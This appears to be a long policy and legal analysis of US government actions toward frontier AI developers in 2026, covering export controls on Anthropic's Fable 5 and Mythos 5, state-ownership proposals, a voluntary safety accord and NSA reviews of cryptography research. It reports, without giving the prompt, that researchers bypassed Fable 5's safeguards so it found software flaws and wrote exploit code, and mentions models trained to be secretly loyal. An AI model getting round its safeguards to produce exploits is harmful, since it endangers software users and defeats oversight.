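Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, seven weeks before the framework was due. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that used it to defend their software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

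Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained over who could use Mythos. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

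On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. The White House asked the NSA to examine the problem, and the agency agreed that users could bypass the safeguards, according to a WIRED story reposted as *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

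At 1 p.m. the next day, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. The company did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

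This was an is-informed letter. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

For export purposes, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer in Seattle on a work visa could not use Fable 5, because Commerce treated her access as a deemed export. An American on holiday in Paris could not use it either, because the letter covered every destination outside the United States. Only citizens and permanent residents who were inside the country could still use the model.

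Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately and any mistake could bring a penalty, so Anthropic shut out everyone, including users in allied governments. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which could let it comply more selectively next time.

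The shutdown gave officials what they had demanded by telephone that afternoon. Commerce has no obvious power under export law to recall a product from American customers. But the ban on serving foreigners had the same effect, because Anthropic could not tell foreign customers from American ones. It is unclear whether Lutnick expected this when he signed the letter.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

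The legal answer depends on what the developer has made available. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and remote access to it.

Export law applies most naturally to the weights, because giving a foreigner a copy resembles handing over a blueprint. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights, which stayed on servers, so a control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees who worked with them directly.

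Export rules might also cover individual outputs. They define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped somebody build controlled hacking software could meet that definition, but an answer unrelated to any controlled item could not. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not distinguish between kinds of answers.

The order depended mostly on the third category, remote access, where Commerce's position was weakest. A customer sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed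 a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could answer that access to a model can leak its technology. Through distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of that laborious extraction does not make access a deemed export, the possibility of distillation probably should not either. The comparison helps Anthropic less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still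 an export.

Of the two provisions Lutnick cited, one concerns military intelligence uses in a group of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered Canadians and Britons and named no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That is closer to the government's concern, but it still applies only if something counts as an export.

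Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with rulings that treat published code as speech, an argument also made in the 1990s dispute over encryption exports. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government. The company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

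### Two accounts of the flaw

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model then identified weaknesses in software and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered and how the company responded.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei that day.

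Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, which revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses. The company did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, because all of them have safeguards that someone can get around.

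These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Security experts told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that this type of repair would take weeks and might not prevent new flaws. So with 90 minutes' notice, Anthropic could only choose whether to withdraw the models, and it chose not to until it received the letter.

The public evidence about the flaw's severity favours Anthropic. The company later gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also show how to exploit the weakness in question.

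Those were Anthropic's own tests, but outside specialists reached a similar view. More than 100 of them, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to lift the order. Their letter, quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. They argued that the flaw only let users review code for security problems, which defenders do every day. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research, agreed and called the restrictions "heavy handed", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic had chosen to show her the research, and many of the signatories used such models in their work. Still, others could check the reasons they gave, while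 the NSA's assessment remained private.

Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public, so even a small gap in them might point to larger ones. This gave the government a better argument than the flaw itself. Some observers told Anthropic it had brought the trouble on itself by advertising the danger. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, so someone who got past them might still be far from anything dangerous. Nobody had yet found a technique that defeated the safeguards broadly, though the company expected that somebody eventually would.

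One official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That would have been a reason to delay Fable 5 even if Amazon had found nothing. But the government should have raised it before 9 June, when it apparently let the release go ahead.

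### The settlement

Anthropic did not sue this time. Its engineers met officials in Washington, and the two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

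Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sent them to an older model. The company had therefore made its product somewhat less useful to stop something it considered routine.

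Anthropic also made four promises about future models and research:

1. It would give government evaluators earlier and wider access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. They could test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. It would investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials would also see its threat reports before publication.
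3. It would set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for government testing.
4. It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The promises gave the government no formal veto over releases, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Lutnick nevertheless described the talks as a licensing agency would, as work to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It is unclear what persuaded him to lift the controls. Anthropic says Commerce's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

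Each side got much of what it wanted. Anthropic recovered its product within three weeks and kept the final say over later releases, at least formally. The government got the withdrawal it had first demanded, tighter safeguards and a promise of earlier access.

HSF Kramer, a law firm, suggests that cooperation may work faster than litigation in such cases. The difference in speed may be small, since Judge Lin had suspended most of the penalties in the Pentagon dispute 22 days after the designation letter reached Anthropic. But a judge might have hesitated to restore access to a model that the NSA had called unsafe, and even if Anthropic had won, Commerce could have tried another legal theory. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially for an initial public offering, so a long fight over its best products would have been expensive.

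### Regulation, bargaining or punishment

The order used a regulatory power but had few other features of regulation. Commerce published no standard for models to meet and gave Anthropic no reasons it could respond to. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. That order put no duty on developers, and agencies had not yet designed the framework it described.

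Some evidence suggests the controls were meant to punish Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Another official told Axios that colleagues who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance now felt it had "screwed us". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thought some export limits on frontier models might be justified, questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced these controls.

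Punishment for the Pentagon dispute does not explain the order's timing or outcome well. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April, and officials denied any link to the dispute. They issued the order after a report from one of Anthropic's own investors and lifted it once the company had made changes. They are not known to have asked Anthropic to give up its two limits on military use.

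OpenAI also faced limits that month, although it was on much better terms with the administration. Officials asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it released the model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. It received no known export order, perhaps because it complied. Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier had shown what might happen if it refused.

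Bargaining therefore describes the episode best. Officials threatened export controls over the telecommunications company, made a demand a few weeks later, on 12 June, and imposed the controls when Anthropic refused. They then restored access in stages as Anthropic made concessions. Resentment from earlier disputes probably made officials quicker to act and less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances.

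Anthropic did not object in principle to the state blocking a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to stop a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency with roughly that power. It would review models for up to 30 days before release and check urgent claims within 72 hours. A narrow flaw might lead to repair and monitoring, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

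Under that system, technical reviewers would have seen Amazon's report before any cabinet secretary acted on it. Finding enough reviewers would be the hardest part. According to Rasser, Commerce's existing testing centre has about 30 staff. An agency that cannot check a company's claims in three days would have to trust either the company or whoever reported it.

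## Proposals for state ownership of AI developers, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department put heavy pressure on Anthropic in 2026, though neither owned any shares in it. A widely read 2024 forecast had predicted that the US government would go much further and take charge of frontier AI.

### What forecasters expected in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) He expected that a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, would help convince Washington that AI was a decisive military technology. The leading developers would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions on chips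 and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might do this without buying the companies, through contracts like those it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin or a joint venture with developers and cloud companies.

By December 2026, some of this had happened. Mythos's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and they took a close interest in who could use it. But the developers had not merged, and Congress had not appropriated trillions. His deadline has not passed, so he could still be right. So far he has been wrong about how the government would act. He expected a "suave orchestration", but President Trump responded to a contract dispute by ordering every federal agency to stop using a leading developer's models.

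Later in 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis argued that a single government project was unlikely because investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry and several of the companies were too big to buy. The group expected "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control gradually through many partial measures. It sorted these measures into 13 categories, including inspections, security clearances for researchers, approval of customers, limits on uses, and shareholdings. It expected officials to add measures as their security worries grew, and to take over a company completely only as a last resort.

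This forecast describes 2026 better. The government approved a list of organizations that could use Mythos, asked OpenAI to stagger a release and put export controls on two Anthropic models, all without taking ownership. But the forecast covers everything from reporting rules to a full buyout, so few outcomes could contradict it. It also assumes that officials tighten control because they see more danger, but the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, and Judge Lin found that the government had imposed the wider penalties on Anthropic partly to retaliate for its public criticism.

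Forethought, another research organization, tentatively argued against a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) because it would concentrate too much power. It also argued that rising training costs would not make centralization inevitable, because there is room for a second project as long as total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If customers would spend $100 billion in total, for example, two developers could split the market and each cover costs of $40 billion, but not $60 billion.

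Several American developers were still competing at the end of 2026, which fits Forethought's view, although nothing has yet tested its larger worry about power. Having several developers keeps any one of them from becoming too powerful, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that it also makes each one easier to punish, a drawback Forethought did not discuss. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply the armed forces instead.

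### Intel and US Steel

The US government did become a shareholder in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used money it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5%, but only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%.

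The government's investment in Intel is passive on paper, but about two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan stayed on as chief executive.

The US government owns no ordinary shares in US Steel but can veto some company decisions. It let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025 in return for a golden share, a device Britain had used for its privatized aircraft companies. US Steel needs Trump's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cut promised investment, send production abroad or close certain plants early. That September, the company planned to stop sending steel slabs to its mill in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Wall Street Journal, Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

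Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the government also owned shares in mining and quantum computing companies. The government had often demanded these shares in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition. The Council on Foreign Relations sees such deals as a single pattern of state behaviour. Both the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer have objected to this behaviour.

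Frontier AI developers had no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares. For the government to get shares without paying, the companies would have to donate them or Congress would have to take them.

### A gift of 5% or a tax of 50%

OpenAI suggested donating shares to the government. *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, published by NOTUS, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had periodically discussed government shareholdings with senior officials since Trump returned to office. Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner with the companies".

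Trump's cabinet had not settled on how to structure the AI stakes. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. OpenAI's aim was for other developers to give a similar share, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

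OpenAI presents the idea as a way to share the gains from AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. For OpenAI, at least, a 5% stake would be a low price if it made officials more reluctant to block a release.

The suspicion fits Anthropic less well, because TechSpot reported that the company was not involved in the talks about handing over equity. Senator Bernie Sanders noted in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic had proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." The company therefore seems open to public investment in AI, but it is not known to have offered the government any of its own shares.

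On 18 June, Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would take ten times as much as OpenAI had offered. The tax would cover companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, opposing company decisions it considered harmful to Americans and supporting those it considered beneficial, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his office.

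A sovereign wealth fund usually invests surplus state revenue, as Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, but this one would start with the companies' own stock. Sanders's office estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion, enough for a 5% annual dividend of more than $1,000 per person. The office is only partly right that the companies would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, and the payments to households would shrink.

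The payments could also weaken the public's control. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 39% in five years.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and no frontier developer was known to have given the government shares.

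### The argument for public ownership

Sanders wants public dividends and Aschenbrenner wants a wartime project, but they argue in much the same way. Both say that AI is dangerous, that its private owners are not accountable for it, and that the state would govern it better, so the state needs to own it or at least control it as an owner would.

One argument for state ownership is that the technology is dangerous. Sanders fears AI that acts independently of people, and Aschenbrenner expects AI weapons to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. By December 2026 it was hard to argue that frontier models were harmless, since Anthropic had kept one of its own from general release. A better reply is that the danger comes from particular capabilities, such as attacking software, which the government can restrict without owning the parts of the company that do harmless work. Adam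 Thierer makes a related argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he prefers general regulation and broad-based taxes to any form of state ownership.

Aschenbrenner argues that private owners are unaccountable. He compares letting a chief executive control superintelligence to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He also says the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

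Companies also face checks from courts, customers and their own staff. Forethought points out that rival developers have the expertise and incentive to expose each other's misconduct, and that a single project would remove this check. These checks do little to protect people who never bought the product and cannot easily sue, so the premise should be taken seriously. But Congress could protect them by imposing legal duties on developers, whoever owns the shares.

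Aschenbrenner argues that the state would govern AI better than private companies would, because courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. He also thinks only the state can protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. But he is "not confident that a government project would be competent", and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his atomic research.

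Concentration of power is a bigger problem than competence. A single project would put the most capable AI within reach of one president, and few people outside it could object or even know what it was doing. Forethought warns that insiders could more easily train models to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer independent experts could detect it. A well-designed project could have internal checks, but its leaders could later abandon them. Aschenbrenner's own example of an officer refusing an illegal order also weakens his case, because an AI system trained to obey may not refuse one.

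State ownership may also do little to reduce the risks of the technology itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with light regulation of private companies and rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. It rates the national project as better on misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, but worse on war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who prefer an international halt, but they give someone mainly worried about losing control of AI little reason to favor state ownership.

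Sanders tries to limit the White House's control over his proposed fund. The president would nominate commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The fund's independence would then depend largely on whether the president could fire them, and in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to prevent such dismissals.

The weakest premise is that ownership gives the state the control it needs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline worldwide without owning any of the company, while the government's 10% stake in Intel gives it almost no formal say over Intel's products. Ownership helps most when the state wants a company to make something new. In 2016 Apple could object that the FBI was forcing its engineers to write software. A state that controlled the company could have appointed directors willing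 to have the software written.

Ownership also gives the regulator a financial reason to be lenient, as Axios noted about OpenAI's offer. Suppose government testers want to delay an OpenAI model by six months, and investors expect the delay to cut the company's value by 10%. The public's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and officials might have to explain smaller payments to voters. If only OpenAI had given shares, the government could also profit by restricting OpenAI's competitors. Equal holdings in every developer would remove that incentive, but the government would still gain from letting the whole industry move quickly. Lutnick would have faced this conflict, since he had been considering where to put the government's AI shares before he signed the order against Anthropic's models.

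### How the type of holding affects a company's policies

| Type of holding | Example | Use limits | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Intel | The company keeps control | The company keeps control, but its regulator gains from releases |
| Half the votes | Sanders's bill | The state can block changes but needs other votes to make them | The state can block releases that go to a vote |
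| Veto | US Steel | The state can block changes, if the veto covers them | The state can block releases, if the veto covers them |
| Full control | Crypto AG under the CIA | The state decides | The state decides |

OpenAI's 5% would probably belong in the first row, though nobody has published its terms.

Sanders's article proposed equal representation for the public on each company's board. Half the votes would make it easier for the state to stop a release than to remove a use limit, because a tied vote defeats a motion. If a board of eight split evenly, it could neither approve a new model nor drop a ban on autonomous weapons. Under such a board, Anthropic's two limits could have stayed in place despite the Pentagon's ultimatum, while Fable 5 might never have been released. Managers make many of these decisions without asking the board, so the rules on what needs a vote could matter as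 much as the size of the state's holding.

A golden share could be limited to a veto over releases, which would let the state hold back a dangerous model without giving it any interest in the company's profits. But officials could also use the veto as leverage, refusing to approve a new model until the developer dropped an unrelated use limit. A developer with billions of dollars depending on the release would find that hard to resist, and the Granite City case suggests that officials might only need to mention the veto.

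If the government fully controlled a developer, it would decide the limits on how the company's technology is used. Employees could still resign, but there would be no separate owner who could refuse. Aschenbrenner's contracting model might come close to this without the government buying any shares. If a national project paid for most of a developer's advanced work, the developer would be about as free as Lockheed to refuse its main customer.

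## Voluntary commitments and secret requests, September to December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not given the US government shares in the frontier AI developers or passed a law requiring licenses for their models. Officials still got much of what they wanted through the companies' signed public commitments and through private requests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists the executives who met him: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

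The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* also calls it "morally binding". It calls for each company to have safety controls, an internal team to monitor them, an independent audit and board oversight. For example, a company might adopt a control that stops its models from helping to make a pathogen. The internal team would test whether the control works, the auditor would check those tests, and the board would hear about any failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

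In early October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA. The task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) adds that by the same date they would publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biological security. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that board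 reviews are also scheduled for January.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Other laws might apply in limited cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a developer for advertising an audit it never had, but not for skipping the audit itself.

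Officials could also react informally. In June they complained that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order that imposed no duty on it. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon still have the powers they used against the company this year, and a voluntary accord does not stop them from using those powers against a developer that skips an audit.

The accord is poor evidence of what a company can refuse, because it contained little that the signatories opposed. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor may be reluctant to fail a client it wants to keep. The promises could matter more later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A developer that has already hired an auditor and set up a monitoring team would find it hard to tell Congress that such a law was unworkable.

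### Private reviews of unreleased models

The June executive order had also promised a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials finished the framework in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but that the White House did not plan to publish it.

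Fortune (2026) described some of the reported contents. A submitted model would stay in a high-security environment during a review of up to 30 days. The environment would log everyone who used the model, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. This could close a safety gap, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders test it. It could also be expensive, since a developer that relies on its newest model to write code would have to go back to an older one for up to a month.

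Smaller companies that made open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them, and some worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Because they could not read the standard, they could neither meet it nor argue that it was unfair. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the unpublished framework and the June export controls together amount to licensing.

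In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had disclosed, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of how the government handled the encryption problem.

His article names none of the models. "Several" might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose releases the government had openly restricted in June. If it refers only to those, his reporting adds little. If there were others, developers have delayed or abandoned products at the government's request without their customers finding out.

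VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. The Commerce Department's small testing centre could hardly do it alone. But the NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers, so it may not judge such a model only by the danger to the public.

Secrecy also prevents outside security specialists from defending a developer whose model officials reject. In June, they could challenge the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because the dispute was public. A developer may still prefer secrecy, because news that the NSA thought its model unsafe could frighten customers and investors.

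### The pause in cryptography research

As late as 28 July, Anthropic was publishing AI-assisted cryptographic attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that the company's researchers found with Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

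VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times revealed the request on 3 December, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither company had confirmed or denied the request.

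Four days later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, went further, citing two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this work at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, writing the day before the Reuters story, was unsure whether every company had agreed.

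Between these reports, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that did not mention a pause. The companies said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

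The statement and the reports can both be accurate. A company can stop looking for new attacks and still restrict access to the ones it has found. But the statement also says, in the present tense, that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests some work continues. It withholds the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came before or after the reported pauses. The most likely explanation is that most of the research stopped while a few people kept testing, roughly as the NSA had asked.

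The government's warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weakness was serious but would take years to exploit. Independent cryptographers could not check this because neither the government nor the companies named an affected algorithm.

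### From a request to a rule

The NSA has since drafted stricter terms and shown them to the companies, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA might be the first to see any significant code-breaking result, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

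Requiring clearances would be a large change, because the government often requires them of private employees who do secret work for it but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If a French mathematician at an American developer discovered a flaw in a cipher and the government classified the result, she could lose the right to read her own work. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers already face that prospect. Companies would have to seek exemptions for such people or reassign the research to Americans.

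The government may not be able to classify a private company's mathematics. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A theorem that a company proved with its own staff and computers would not normally qualify, but work by a small team under NSA direction might. The arrangement the agency requested could therefore make it easier to impose secrecy later.

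IBM also kept quiet about the design of DES without any known order to do so, but everyone could see that it was withholding something. The 1981 review scheme was public and voluntary for authors, and anyone who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a five-member committee. In 2026 the companies could apparently refuse too, but the public learned of the request only from leaks, and there was no known way to appeal.

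So far the NSA has mostly prevailed. It wanted the research to stop and the findings to stay private, and if the Reuters sources are right, it got both by asking. The companies also got something they wanted when the NSA publicly called for a faster move to new forms of encryption. All three welcomed the call, according to VandeHei, and it came sooner than they had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

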